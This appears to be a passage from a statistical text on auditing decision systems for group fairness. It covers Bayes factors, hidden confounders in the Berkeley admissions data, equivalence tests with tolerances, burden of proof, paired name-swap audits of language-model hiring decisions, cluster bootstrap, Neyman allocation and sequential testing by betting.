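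Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculations can be valid even when done after the data are collected. That is right if the auditor takes the disparity from outside the sample, such as from a legal standard, and uses the power to judge the design. Greenland would still use intervals to interpret the results. Intervals also let others combine several small audits, so an audit with low power can still contribute useful data.

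### Bayes factors

Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can measure support for the null hypothesis, because it compares how probable the data are under fairness and under unfairness. Multiplying the prior odds of fairness by the Bayes factor gives the new odds.

Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables*, give a formula for comparing two groups. If the decision-maker approves a of n₁ people in one group and b of n₂ in the other, the Bayes factor in favour of fairness is

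[C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, b) / C(n₁ + n₂, a + b)] × (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 1).

The part in square brackets is the probability of the observed table in Fisher's exact test. For the earlier employer who approved all three men and none of the three women, it is 0.05. The Bayes factor is 0.05 × 16/7 = 0.114, which means the data are 8.75 times as probable under unfairness as under fairness. If the employer had approved two men and one woman, the Bayes factor would be 1.03, and the auditor would learn almost nothing.

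The next table shows the Bayes factor for samples with equal approval rates and for samples with a 20-point gap.

| People per group | Observed rates of 50% and 50% | Observed rates of 50% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 for fairness | 1.4 for fairness |
| 20 | 2.7 for fairness | 1.2 for fairness |
| 100 | 5.7 for fairness | 11 against |
| 1,000 | 18 for fairness | About 10¹⁷ against |

On the scale that Jamil and colleagues use, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, and strong evidence starts at 10. Even when both groups have identical rates of 50%, strong evidence of fairness requires about 310 people per group. Evidence for fairness builds slowly because the hypothesis of unfairness includes very small disparities, which predict almost the same data as fairness does. The Bayes factor for fairness grows roughly with the square root of the sample size when the rates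 are identical, while the Bayes factor against fairness grows exponentially when the rates differ by a fixed amount.

The square root also causes Lindley's paradox, which *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) discusses. With 100,000 people per group and rates around 50%, a gap of 0.44 points is just significant at the 5% level. The Bayes factor still favours exact fairness by 26 to 1, because a gap that small is much closer to zero than to most of the disparities the unfair hypothesis allows.

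A Bayes factor therefore depends on what the auditor expects unfairness to look like. The formula above assumes that every pair of approval rates is equally likely under unfairness, a default that *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* also uses. Under this assumption, the average gap between the two rates is 33 percentage points, far more than most auditors would expect. The table shows how much the assumption matters in Wang's example.

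| Assumption about unfair systems | Result |
|---|---|
| Every pair of rates is equally likely | Favours fairness, 2.5 to 1 |
| The groups' log-odds differ moderately | Favours fairness, about 1.7 to 1 |
| The true rates are exactly 30% and 40% | Favours unfairness, 2.1 to 1 |

The last assumption copies the rates from the sample, so it gives the strongest possible case against fairness. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) recommends the middle one as the default prior. This prior treats the difference in log-odds as normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

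The choice of prior matters most when the outcome is rare. Dablander and colleagues re-analysed a trial in which 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost a pregnancy. The Bayes factor for no difference was 12.30 under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely and 1.17 under the log-odds prior. For two groups of 100 with no events, the Bayes factors are 50.75 and 1.40. Even a large difference in log-odds barely changes a rate near zero, so under the log-odds prior two low rates are unsurprising whether or not the groups differ. A company whose fraud detector flagged nobody in two groups of 100 could therefore report either strong evidence of fairness or almost none, depending on the prior.

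A Bayes factor depends on the sampling plan as well as the prior. For one table of 130 people, Jamil and colleagues obtained a Bayes factor against independence of 3.04 if both margins were fixed in advance and 9.19 if nothing was. An auditor who reports a Bayes factor should therefore state the prior and the sampling plan, and show how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

### Unfairness that more data cannot reveal

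Everything so far concerns sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. But conditional independence can hold exactly even when a person's group directly affects the decision. In that case, the system would pass even a perfect test on unlimited data.

Bhadane and colleagues build an example from the XOR ("exclusive or") operation, which checks whether two yes-or-no values differ. Suppose most men apply to department X and most women to department Y. The committee secretly tosses a fair coin for each applicant and decides as follows.

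| Applicant | Heads | Tails | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, department X | Admit | Reject | 50% |
| Woman, department X | Reject | Admit | 50% |
| Man, department Y | Reject | Admit | 50% |
| Woman, department Y | Admit | Reject | 50% |

Sex affects every decision, because the result would have been the opposite if the applicant had been of the other sex, with the same department and coin toss. Yet men and women have the same chance of admission in each department, so admission is independent of sex given department. Only someone who saw the coin tosses could detect the effect.

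This process is unfair under a counterfactual definition, which requires that changing an applicant's sex never change that applicant's result, but fair under an interventional one, which requires that changing everyone's sex leave each department's admission rate the same. The example works only if the coin is perfectly balanced. If heads came up 60% of the time, department X would admit 60% of men and 40% of women, and a large enough audit would find the disparity.

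A hidden difference between applicants is a more realistic problem. Suppose men and women are equally able overall, but weaker women are less likely than weaker men to apply to a certain department. Suppose also that the department prefers men at each level of ability.

| Applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Weak | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
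| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

An auditor who has no record of ability sees equal rates, although women are at a 10-point disadvantage at each level of ability. Conversely, if the department admitted women at the same rates as equally able men, it would admit 60% of the women and 50% of the men, and appear to favour women. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the original Berkeley analysis, with applicants' state of residence as the hidden factor.

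Bhadane and colleagues worked out what an auditor can still conclude when hidden factors may affect both the choice of department and admission. They assume that no hidden factor affects both sex and either department choice or admission. Their test uses the instrumental-variable inequalities, which Judea Pearl published in 1995.

If sex has no direct effect on admission, each person has a fixed result for a given department, such as C, which would be the same if they were of the other sex. Some share of people would get in if they applied to C, and the rest would not. The men who applied to C and got in, as a share of all men, cannot exceed the share of people who would get in. The women who applied to C and were rejected, as a share of all women, cannot exceed the share of people who would not get in. The two figures therefore cannot add up to more than 100%. The same is true with the sexes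 reversed, and for every department.

Sex directly affects admission if the share of men who apply to a department and get in, plus the share of women who apply to it and are rejected, is above 100%. For example, suppose 90% of men and 80% of women apply to one department, which admits 80% of its male applicants and 10% of its female applicants. Then 72% of all men applied and got in, and 72% of all women applied and were rejected, for a total of 144%.

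In the data on Berkeley's six largest departments, the highest total is only 26%, for department C. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of rates that were plausible given the data, and none violated the inequalities. They concluded that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from these data. They also proved that whenever the inequalities hold, a process in which sex has no direct effect could have produced the same rates. A process with a direct effect could have produced them too.

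The Berkeley data could hardly have failed this test. Department C received applications from 12% of the men and 32% of the women, so its total could not have exceeded 44% even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The other departments' limits were lower. The test had no power, like Fisher's test on three men and three women, but here adding more applicants with the same preferences would not have given it any.

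Allowing for hidden factors can also overturn a finding of unfairness. Bhadane and colleagues examined 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.6% of men and 3.7% of women. The difference persists within academic fields, so a test of conditional independence finds unfairness, assuming no hidden factor affects both choice of field and the award. When they allowed for such a factor, the verdict was again "undecidable".

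## Testing whether a disparity stays within a tolerance

To show that a system is fair, an auditor has to choose a tolerance, the largest acceptable disparity, and use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out anything larger. When the sample is small, a system hardly ever passes this test, even though an ordinary significance test usually finds no significant disparity.

### Three null hypotheses

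Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The auditor can start from any of three null hypotheses.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | Who needs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The disparity is zero | Some disparity exists, perhaps a trivial one | The accuser |
| The disparity is at most 5 points | The disparity is unacceptable | The accuser |
| The disparity is more than 5 points | The system is fair within the tolerance | The employer |

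A test supports fairness only when it rejects the hypothesis that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance test in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* instead tests the hypothesis that the disparity is within the tolerance, so it passes unfair systems even more readily than an ordinary test for zero disparity. With 100 people per group and rates around 50%, it misses a true disparity of 15 points nearly 60% of the time.

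The auditor presumes the null hypothesis until the data contradict it, so choosing it assigns the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules for hiring software mention "statistically significant" audits without specifying a null hypothesis. The rules therefore leave open whether the auditor has to prove bias or the employer has to prove its absence.

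### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests the null hypothesis that the gap is −5 points or lower, and the other that it is +5 points or higher. The system passes only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

In the earlier audit, a system selected 39% of 4,000 people in one group and 40% of 20,000 in another. The gap is −1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.85 points. This is 4.7 standard errors above the lower tolerance limit of −5 points and 7.1 below the upper limit of +5. Each one-sided test requires a distance of 1.645 standard errors, so the system passes.

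The auditor can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed gap. Here it runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points. The system passes if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% test because the true gap can lie beyond only one of these limits, so an unfair system can pass only if the interval misses the true gap on that side. In Wang's audit of 40 and 200 people, the 90% interval runs from −23 to +3 points, so the system does not pass.

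Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about the same dose as the original. Lo, Datta and Salami (2024), in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing*, drew on this work to propose a significance test and power calculation for fairness metrics. They object to the common practice of passing any model whose observed metric falls within a fixed range, since a narrow pass or failure in a small sample may be due to chance. For example, if the true disparity is 10 points and the auditor samples 100 people per group, the observed gap will fall within a 5-point tolerance about 22% of the time. An equivalence test limits such false passes to about 5%, but with a sample this small, no model can pass it.

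### The number of cases needed to show fairness

If the true disparity is zero and both rates are p, an equivalence test with tolerance δ has 80% power when each group has

n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

people. The 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.28)². The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failing at each end of the tolerance, or 20% in all. For rates of 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, this gives 8.56 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,700 people per group. Detecting a 5-point disparity with the same power takes about 1,570, so proving perfect fairness costs only slightly more than detecting unfairness.

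Few systems are perfectly fair, however, and the cost rises quickly as the true disparity approaches the tolerance.

| True disparity | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 3,400 |
| 3 points | 7,700 |
| 4 points | 31,000 |

The planning formula in Huang and Hooker's *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) accounts for the test failing at only one end of the tolerance range. When the true disparity is zero, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,240 people per group in this example, but the test then has about 60% power instead of 80%.

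No system can pass if the sample is too small. When rates are near 50% and each group has fewer than about 540 people, the 90% interval is more than 10 points wide, so it cannot fit inside the tolerance even if the observed rates are identical.

Criteria with several parts need larger samples to reach the same power. To show equalized odds within a tolerance, the auditor has to test both the true positive rates and the false positive rates, and the system has to pass both tests. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a system that is unfair on either rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rate. But if each test has 80% power, a perfectly fair system passes both only 64% of the time.

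The choice of metric can matter as much as the sample size. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calculates power for medical models, using a tolerance of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between two groups' rates. In its standard scenario, a model detects 75% of sick patients in both groups. Showing that the detection rates are equivalent takes about 1,200 patients in total, while showing it for the miss rates takes about 11,100. The two rates contain the same information, but a change of one percentage point is proportionally larger for the miss rate, which is only 25%.

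They also examined a model of colorectal cancer recurrence, with data on 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients. The sample gave high power to show equivalence in detection rates but essentially no power to show it for missed cases. At the reported rates, the model would have missed only about 16 recurrences in one group and 18 in the other.

### The three verdicts

Huang and Hooker's audit protocol has three outcomes. A system passes if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it all lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which they stress is not a pass. The table shows this rule applied to a small and a large sample, with rates around 50% and a tolerance of 5 points.

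| Observed gap | 100 people per group | 5,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −12 to +12: inconclusive | −1.6 to +1.6: fair within tolerance |
| 3 points | −9 to +15: inconclusive | +1.4 to +4.6: fair within tolerance |
| 4 points | −8 to +16: inconclusive | +2.4 to +5.6: inconclusive |
| 10 points | −2 to +22: inconclusive | +8.4 to +11.6: unfair |
| 20 points | +9 to +31: unfair | +18.4 to +21.6: unfair |

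An ordinary test would pass the small sample at every gap up to 10 points. It would reject the large sample at 3 points (p = 0.003), although the data show that the disparity is acceptable.

All three verdicts also occur in the data on Berkeley's six largest departments, again with a tolerance of 5 points.

| Department | Men's rate minus women's | 90% interval | Ordinary p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
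| A | −20.3 | −27.0 to −13.7 | 0.00003 | Unfair |
| B | −5.0 | −20.7 to +10.8 | 0.61 | Inconclusive |
| C | +2.9 | −2.6 to +8.3 | 0.39 | Inconclusive |
| D | −1.8 | −7.4 to +3.7 | 0.59 | Inconclusive |
| E | +3.8 | −2.6 to +10.2 | 0.32 | Inconclusive |
| F | −1.1 | −4.2 to +1.9 | 0.54 | Fair within tolerance |

Departments B to F all comfortably pass an ordinary significance test, but only F has enough evidence to show that its disparity is below 5 percentage points. Although Department B has the highest p-value, its evidence of fairness is the weakest because only 25 women applied.

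### Flagging and certifying subgroups

An auditor checking many subgroups may want to flag those with unacceptable disparities or certify those without them. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) presents methods for both that estimate sampling error by resampling the data. In large samples, the flagging method limits the expected share of flags that are false, while the certification method limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate. Certification has the stricter standard because Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag.

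These guarantees can fail in small samples. In one simulation, the chance of a false certificate was supposed to be at most 10%, but it was 17% with 400 cases and 9.5% with 1,600. Power was also low in another simulation, in which the auditor tried to certify the parts of a model's input range with average squared error below a limit. Of the parts that met the limit, the method certified 15% with 100 cases and 71% with 1,600. Under a stricter limit, these shares were 4% and 57%.

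Cherian and Candès also produce confidence bounds that hold for all subgroups at once. Their basic version gave bounds for small groups that were too wide to be useful. A rescaled version largely fixed this but made the bounds for the largest groups somewhat wider.

On the COMPAS data, they flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They also certified, with 90% confidence, that a high-risk rating was correct at least 1.87 points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The second result supports the developer's claim that the ratings were no less accurate for Black defendants, but it is also evidence against exact predictive parity.

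Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test the null hypothesis that a group's disparity is within the tolerance. Their tests can therefore certify a violation, but a group that they do not flag has not been shown to be fair. The paper offers a strict test for formal findings (CEL) and two more sensitive tests for early warnings (SEL and ASEL). Tang, Xie and Zhu simulated audits of 26 groups averaging 38 people each, with a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

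| True disparity in every group | Result | CEL | SEL | ASEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Audits with a false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Exactly at the tolerance | Audits with a false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| 0.25 above the tolerance | Violations found | 29% | 32% | 59% |
| 0.60 above the tolerance | Violations found | 98% | 96% | 98% |

ASEL finds twice as many moderate violations as CEL, but it raises a false alarm in most audits where every group's disparity is only just acceptable. Some false alarms from both screening tests are unrelated to fairness, because one component of each test compares two halves of the same group and triggers about 5% of the time by design, whatever the group's disparity.

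Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, also start by presuming fairness. Their method, counterfactual closeness testing, compares a model's outputs before and after an intervention that removes a sensitive attribute or replaces it with noise. It measures the difference between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the attribute as fair unless the difference is significantly above a tolerance.

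In large samples, the method limits the rate of false positives and eventually detects any difference above the tolerance. It does not limit the chance that an unfair model passes in a small sample. In experiments on data about students and obesity, Fu and colleagues retrained models without the attributes the test had flagged. With a tolerance of 0 or 0.1, the new models were about as fair as models trained without any sensitive attributes, but at 0.3 they were about as unfair as models trained with all of them.

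### Choosing the tolerance

The test's result can depend on the tolerance, which can't be chosen statistically. Tang and colleagues estimate, with 90% confidence, that the COMPAS gap in predictive accuracy is at least 2.51 points. This shows a violation of a 1-point tolerance but not of a 3-point tolerance.

Even the finding at 1 point is less secure, because the calculation treats the rate for white defendants as exactly known. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants and 505 of 854 white defendants rated high risk reoffended. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%.

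The result can also depend on whether the tolerance is a difference or a ratio. Berkeley's department F, which admitted only 6% of men and 7% of women, passes with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. But the 90% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.52 to 1.34, so the test would be inconclusive with a ratio tolerance of 0.80 to 1.25. Watson and colleagues note that with a ratio tolerance such as the four-fifths rule, the ratio of success rates can be within the tolerance while the ratio of failure rates is far outside it.

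Huang and Hooker applied both kinds of tolerance to car insurance. They compared quotes from 34 insurers in Illinois for the same driver in different postcodes, adjusting for the state's estimate of risk and for whether the postcode was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to keep the ratio of prices between mostly minority and other postcodes within 0.80 to 1.25, and the price gap below 5% of the average premium, a figure from a draft Colorado rule on life insurance. All 34 insurers failed, but the one with the smallest gap would have passed on the ratio alone, because the interval for its gap ran from about 8% to 11%. The insurance industry disputes the risk measure, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

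Watson and colleagues argue that the tolerance should be chosen for each application on ethical and clinical grounds, and use the four-fifths figure only to make their results comparable with other work. Fu and colleagues suggest a tolerance of zero for race, up to 0.1 for gender and more for age, but these are their own judgments. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* argues against any single fixed threshold for its measure of disparity. Even in a city where decisions are fair, the measure's expected value is above zero and depends on who lives where and on each person's chance of a bad outcome, so the paper calculates a separate benchmark for each population.

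Whoever chooses the tolerance has to do so before seeing the data. Otherwise a company can pass any audit by setting the tolerance just beyond the end of the confidence interval for its disparity.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Huang and Hooker want firms to prove that their systems are fair, because firms control the systems. They add that a fair firm benefits too, since an ordinary test can never confirm that its system complies. Putting the burden of proof on firms also reverses their incentive to keep samples small, because a firm that has to pass an equivalence test gains from collecting more data and sharing it with the auditor.

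The case for leaving the burden of proof with the accuser is that false accusations do harm. Tang and colleagues want strong evidence before an auditor formally declares a violation, because a mistake can impose regulatory and organisational costs. A fair employer with records on 400 men and 400 women could not pass an equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance if it hired about half of each group. A law that banned the employer's software for failing this test would penalise the employer for being small.

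With the inconclusive verdict, missing evidence doesn't count as proof of either position, but someone still has to decide whether the employer may keep using the software. Letting the employer use it indefinitely puts the burden of proof back on the regulator, while making the employer stop puts the burden on the employer. Huang and Hooker recommend collecting more data or following an escalation procedure the auditor set in advance.

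### Groups too small to clear

The most serious practical objection to equivalence tests is that a system can never pass them when a group is small. With rates near 50% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the smaller group must have at least 271 people before a system can pass, even if the auditor knows the other group's rate exactly. For 80% power, it must have about 860. Many minority groups in an employer's records will never be that large, and Ferrara and colleagues warn that intervals for finely divided groups are often too wide to support any conclusion.

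The Bayesian interval does not make it easier to show that a small group's disparity is within the tolerance. For the subgroup of two people described earlier, the interval was far wider than any reasonable tolerance.

If a regulator allowed a wider tolerance for small groups, the smallest minorities would have the least protection. For a fair system to have an 80% chance of passing with a group of 50, the tolerance would have to be about 21 percentage points.

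When a small group passes the ordinary test, the pass does not show that the disparity is within the tolerance, because it reflects a lack of data. The auditor can still report which disparities the data rule out. Watson and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate and its interval before the yes-or-no verdict. If a group of 50 has the same observed approval rate as a very large comparison group, about 50%, the 90% interval for the disparity is roughly −12 to +12 percentage points. The auditor cannot certify a 5-point tolerance, but can tell the employer and the group's members that a 20-point disparity is unlikely.

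## Audit designs that get more from the same number of decisions

An auditor who cannot get more cases can sometimes learn more from each one. Most of the designs below require some control over which cases the system decides or which ones the auditor collects. Auditors often have that control when testing software, but rarely when working from a record of past human decisions.

### Deciding the same case twice

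Suppose an auditor sends a hiring program the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Differences in merit between applicants, which cause most of the noise in an ordinary audit, then cancel out. The auditor can use McNemar's test, as with the two-person strata described earlier, and count only the discordant pairs, which here are the pairs where changing the name changes the decision.

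The exact version of the test needs at least six flips in the same direction to reject at the 5% level. Six flips against women and none against men give a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, while five and none give 2/32, or 0.0625.

If 5% of pairs flip, an audit of 120 pairs gets six flips on average, but has a 44% chance of getting fewer. The auditor needs 157 pairs for an 80% chance of at least six. If every flip goes against women, the disparity is 5 points and the test has 80% power with 157 pairs. An unpaired audit needs about 1,570 people per group to detect the same disparity, ten times as many. If the flips go three to one against women, the disparity is 2.5 points, and the auditor needs about 30 flips, or roughly 600 pairs. Without pairing, the audit would need about 6,300 people per group.

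The exact test is conservative here too. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates in 9,595 scenarios and recommend the mid-p version, whose error rate never exceeded 5%. It can reject after five flips in one direction, so 134 pairs would be enough in the example. The uncorrected large-sample test can reject after four, but its error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never went above 5.4%.

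### Two audits of language models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 language models whether to call applicants for a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

| Model | Flips favouring White names | Flips favouring Black names | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|
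| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points for White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.7 points for Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.1 points, not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Each of the others either favoured Black names or had no significant gap.

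Gemma's 0.7-point gap is statistically significant only when the analysis uses the pairing. If an auditor treated the decisions as coming from two unrelated groups of 24,024 people, the p-value would be about 0.14. McNemar's test on the pairs gives a p-value far below one in a million, because changing the name made no difference to the decision in 98% of them.

The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from −0.5 to +0.2 points, which is strong evidence that the net gap is small. But changing the name flipped 7% of its decisions. These flips may come from the effects of particular names or from randomness in the model's output. An auditor could investigate by comparing pairs of names from the same group.

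In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They varied only the names on each application and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

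They also planted disparities in the triage rankings to check what their tests could detect. A planted disparity of 0.50 came out as 0.48, but they could not distinguish the estimates for planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. In hiring, an equivalence test with extra data ruled out a ranking penalty above their tolerance of 0.067 places. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

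Showing a model all versions of an application together can make an audit uninformative. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies with different names, the models ranked them equally every time. They also ranked copies equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence of either fairness or hidden bias. The models usually recognised these requests as tests of bias. An auditor should therefore send each version in a separate request, or mix the names among applications of differing quality, which loses some of the precision of pairing.

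### Disparities that a changed name cannot reveal

A paired audit measures the effect of the group marker but misses any disparity caused by other features correlated with group membership. Suppose a program ignores names but rejects everyone who has had a career break, which is 30% of women and 10% of men. Both versions of every application get the same decision, so the audit finds no disparity, even though the rate of rejection for career breaks is 20 percentage points higher for women than for men.

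The audit tests conditional parity with everything else in the application held fixed, including any close proxy for the group. Holding such a proxy fixed is the problem Ritov and colleagues identified.

The result also depends on which marker the auditor changes. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute. A surname, for example, may suggest social class as well as race. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a study of 14.8 million prompts found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Other research found that the prose of a résumé can reveal a person's group even after identifying details are removed. If so, changing only the name may understate the effect of group membership. The auditor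 should also compare the system's decisions on real applicants.

### Repeated prompt templates

The information lost in Wang's earlier example, which repeats each of 10 prompt templates 100 times, depends on how alike the results from one template are. Suppose each repetition is a pair of names, for 1,000 pairs in total. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same template, the sample is worth

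1,000 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent pairs.

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 503 |
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the 10 templates can never provide more information than 100 independent pairs, however many names the auditor adds. For the same number of queries, 100 templates with 10 pairs each would provide as much information as 526 independent pairs.

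To get an interval that accounts for the correlation between results from the same template, the auditor can resample whole templates, a method called the cluster bootstrap. From the 10 templates, the auditor draws 10 at random with replacement, so some usually appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor keeps every result from each template drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process several thousand times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of these gaps.

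Suppose 30 of the 1,000 pairs flip, all against women and all from one template. The gap is 3 points, and treating the pairs as independent gives an interval from about 2 to 4 points. The template bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 9 points. Its lower end is 0 because 35% of the resamples leave out the only template with flips. The model clearly treats women worse on that template, but the audit provides little evidence about other prompts.

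A bootstrap with only 10 templates is rough. An exact alternative is a permutation test that swaps all the group labels within a template together. With k templates, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ, so the auditor needs at least six templates to get below 0.05, just as the paired test needs at least six flips.

Gao and colleagues used four pairs of applications for each job posting, so they resampled the 6,006 postings, and their main conclusions did not change. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic applications in each domain. They allowed for this in their model and tried leaving out each application in turn, but acknowledged that their results may not generalise to other applications.

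### Dividing the sample between groups

An auditor who can choose how many people to sample from each group should take more from the group whose measured rate is noisier. The best division, called Neyman allocation, is in proportion to the standard deviations:

n₁ / n₂ = σ₁ / σ₂.

Singh and colleagues recommend this allocation for fairness audits, where σ is the square root of the variance listed earlier for each criterion. For demographic parity, an equal split needs at most about 1% more cases than the best split if both groups' approval rates are between 20% and 80%.

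The allocation matters more when a criterion uses only some of the cases. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick patients in the majority and 75% in a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The disease affects 40% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The standard deviations are √(0.16/0.4) = 0.63 and √(0.1875/0.1) = 1.37, so about 68% of the sample should come from the minority. The table shows how many patients the auditor needs to detect the 5-point disparity with 80% power.

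| Division of the sample | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 54,200 | 6,000 | 60,300 |
| Equal | 7,100 | 7,100 | 14,300 |
| Neyman | 4,000 | 8,600 | 12,600 |

Sampling equal numbers from each group achieves most of the gain because it includes enough of the minority. It requires no prior knowledge, whereas Neyman allocation requires estimates of both groups' standard deviations.

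### Testing by betting

If an auditor recalculates an ordinary p-value after every decision and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, they will eventually reject even a fair system. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that the auditor can check at any time without this problem.

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. In each round, they bet on the next two decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, who need not be matched. Before seeing the decisions, they choose a stake λ between −1/2 and 1/2. If D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal,

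new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(D for the man − D for the woman)].

With a stake of 1/2, the auditor's wealth rises by half if the program approves only the man, falls by half if it approves only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. The sequence of wealth values is called the wealth process, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the program is fair if wealth reaches 20.

This rule keeps the type I error rate at or below 5%. If men and women have the same approval rate, the average gain is zero whatever the stake, so the expected wealth stays at 1, even if the auditor stops on reaching 20. Because wealth is never negative, a 6% chance of reaching 20 would make the expected wealth at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. This result is called Ville's inequality.

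Rejecting can take more discordant pairs when the auditor is free to stop at any time. With a constant stake of 1/2, the auditor needs eight wins in a row to pass 20, while a one-sided exact test with a fixed number of discordant pairs can reject after five.

For approval rates of 50% and 30%, the best constant stake is 0.4, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 75 rounds on average. An ordinary test needs 91 cases per group for 80% power, so the saving is small, and in practice the auditor must also learn what to stake. The saving is much greater if the disparity turns out larger than expected. With rates of 80% and 20%, a stake of 1/2 reaches 20 after about 14 rounds, while an auditor who had planned an ordinary test for a 20-point disparity would still collect 91 cases per group.

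Chugg and colleagues choose each stake by a formula that learns from earlier rounds. They tested the method on credit, census and insurance data with disparities of about 3, 9 and 6 points, and compared it with a permutation test run on each new batch of data. The permutation test had far too many false positives without a correction for repeated testing, and with one it was usually slower than betting at the same false positive rate. The paper shows the savings in graphs but gives no overall percentage.

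If the data run out before wealth reaches 20, the auditor may make one random draw and reject with probability equal to wealth divided by 20. A final wealth of 5 gives a 25% chance of rejection. Two auditors with the same data could then reach opposite verdicts, as with the weighted coin for Fisher's test.

To show that a system is fair within a tolerance, the auditor would instead have to bet against the null hypothesis of an equivalence test.

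### Stopping early in practice

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tried a related method that can stop when it finds either violation or compliance. It compares how well each hypothesis fits the data so far. Unlike betting, it does not guarantee its error rates. They used a tolerance of 5 points, a limit of 4,000 queries, and 20 runs for each model.

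| Criterion | True disparity | Average queries | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The method saved about 95% of the queries when the disparity was large, but was usually inconclusive when the disparity was close to the tolerance. A fixed-sample test did better on the 7.5-point disparity and reached the correct verdict every time. However, it used all 3,362 available cases, and the true disparity was defined from those same cases, so the test could hardly be wrong.

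Access to the model's raw scores also reduced the number of queries needed in some tests. For the 9.2-point disparity, the average fell from 2,349 to 708. But the test that uses raw scores compares their averages, which can differ between groups even when approval rates are equal.

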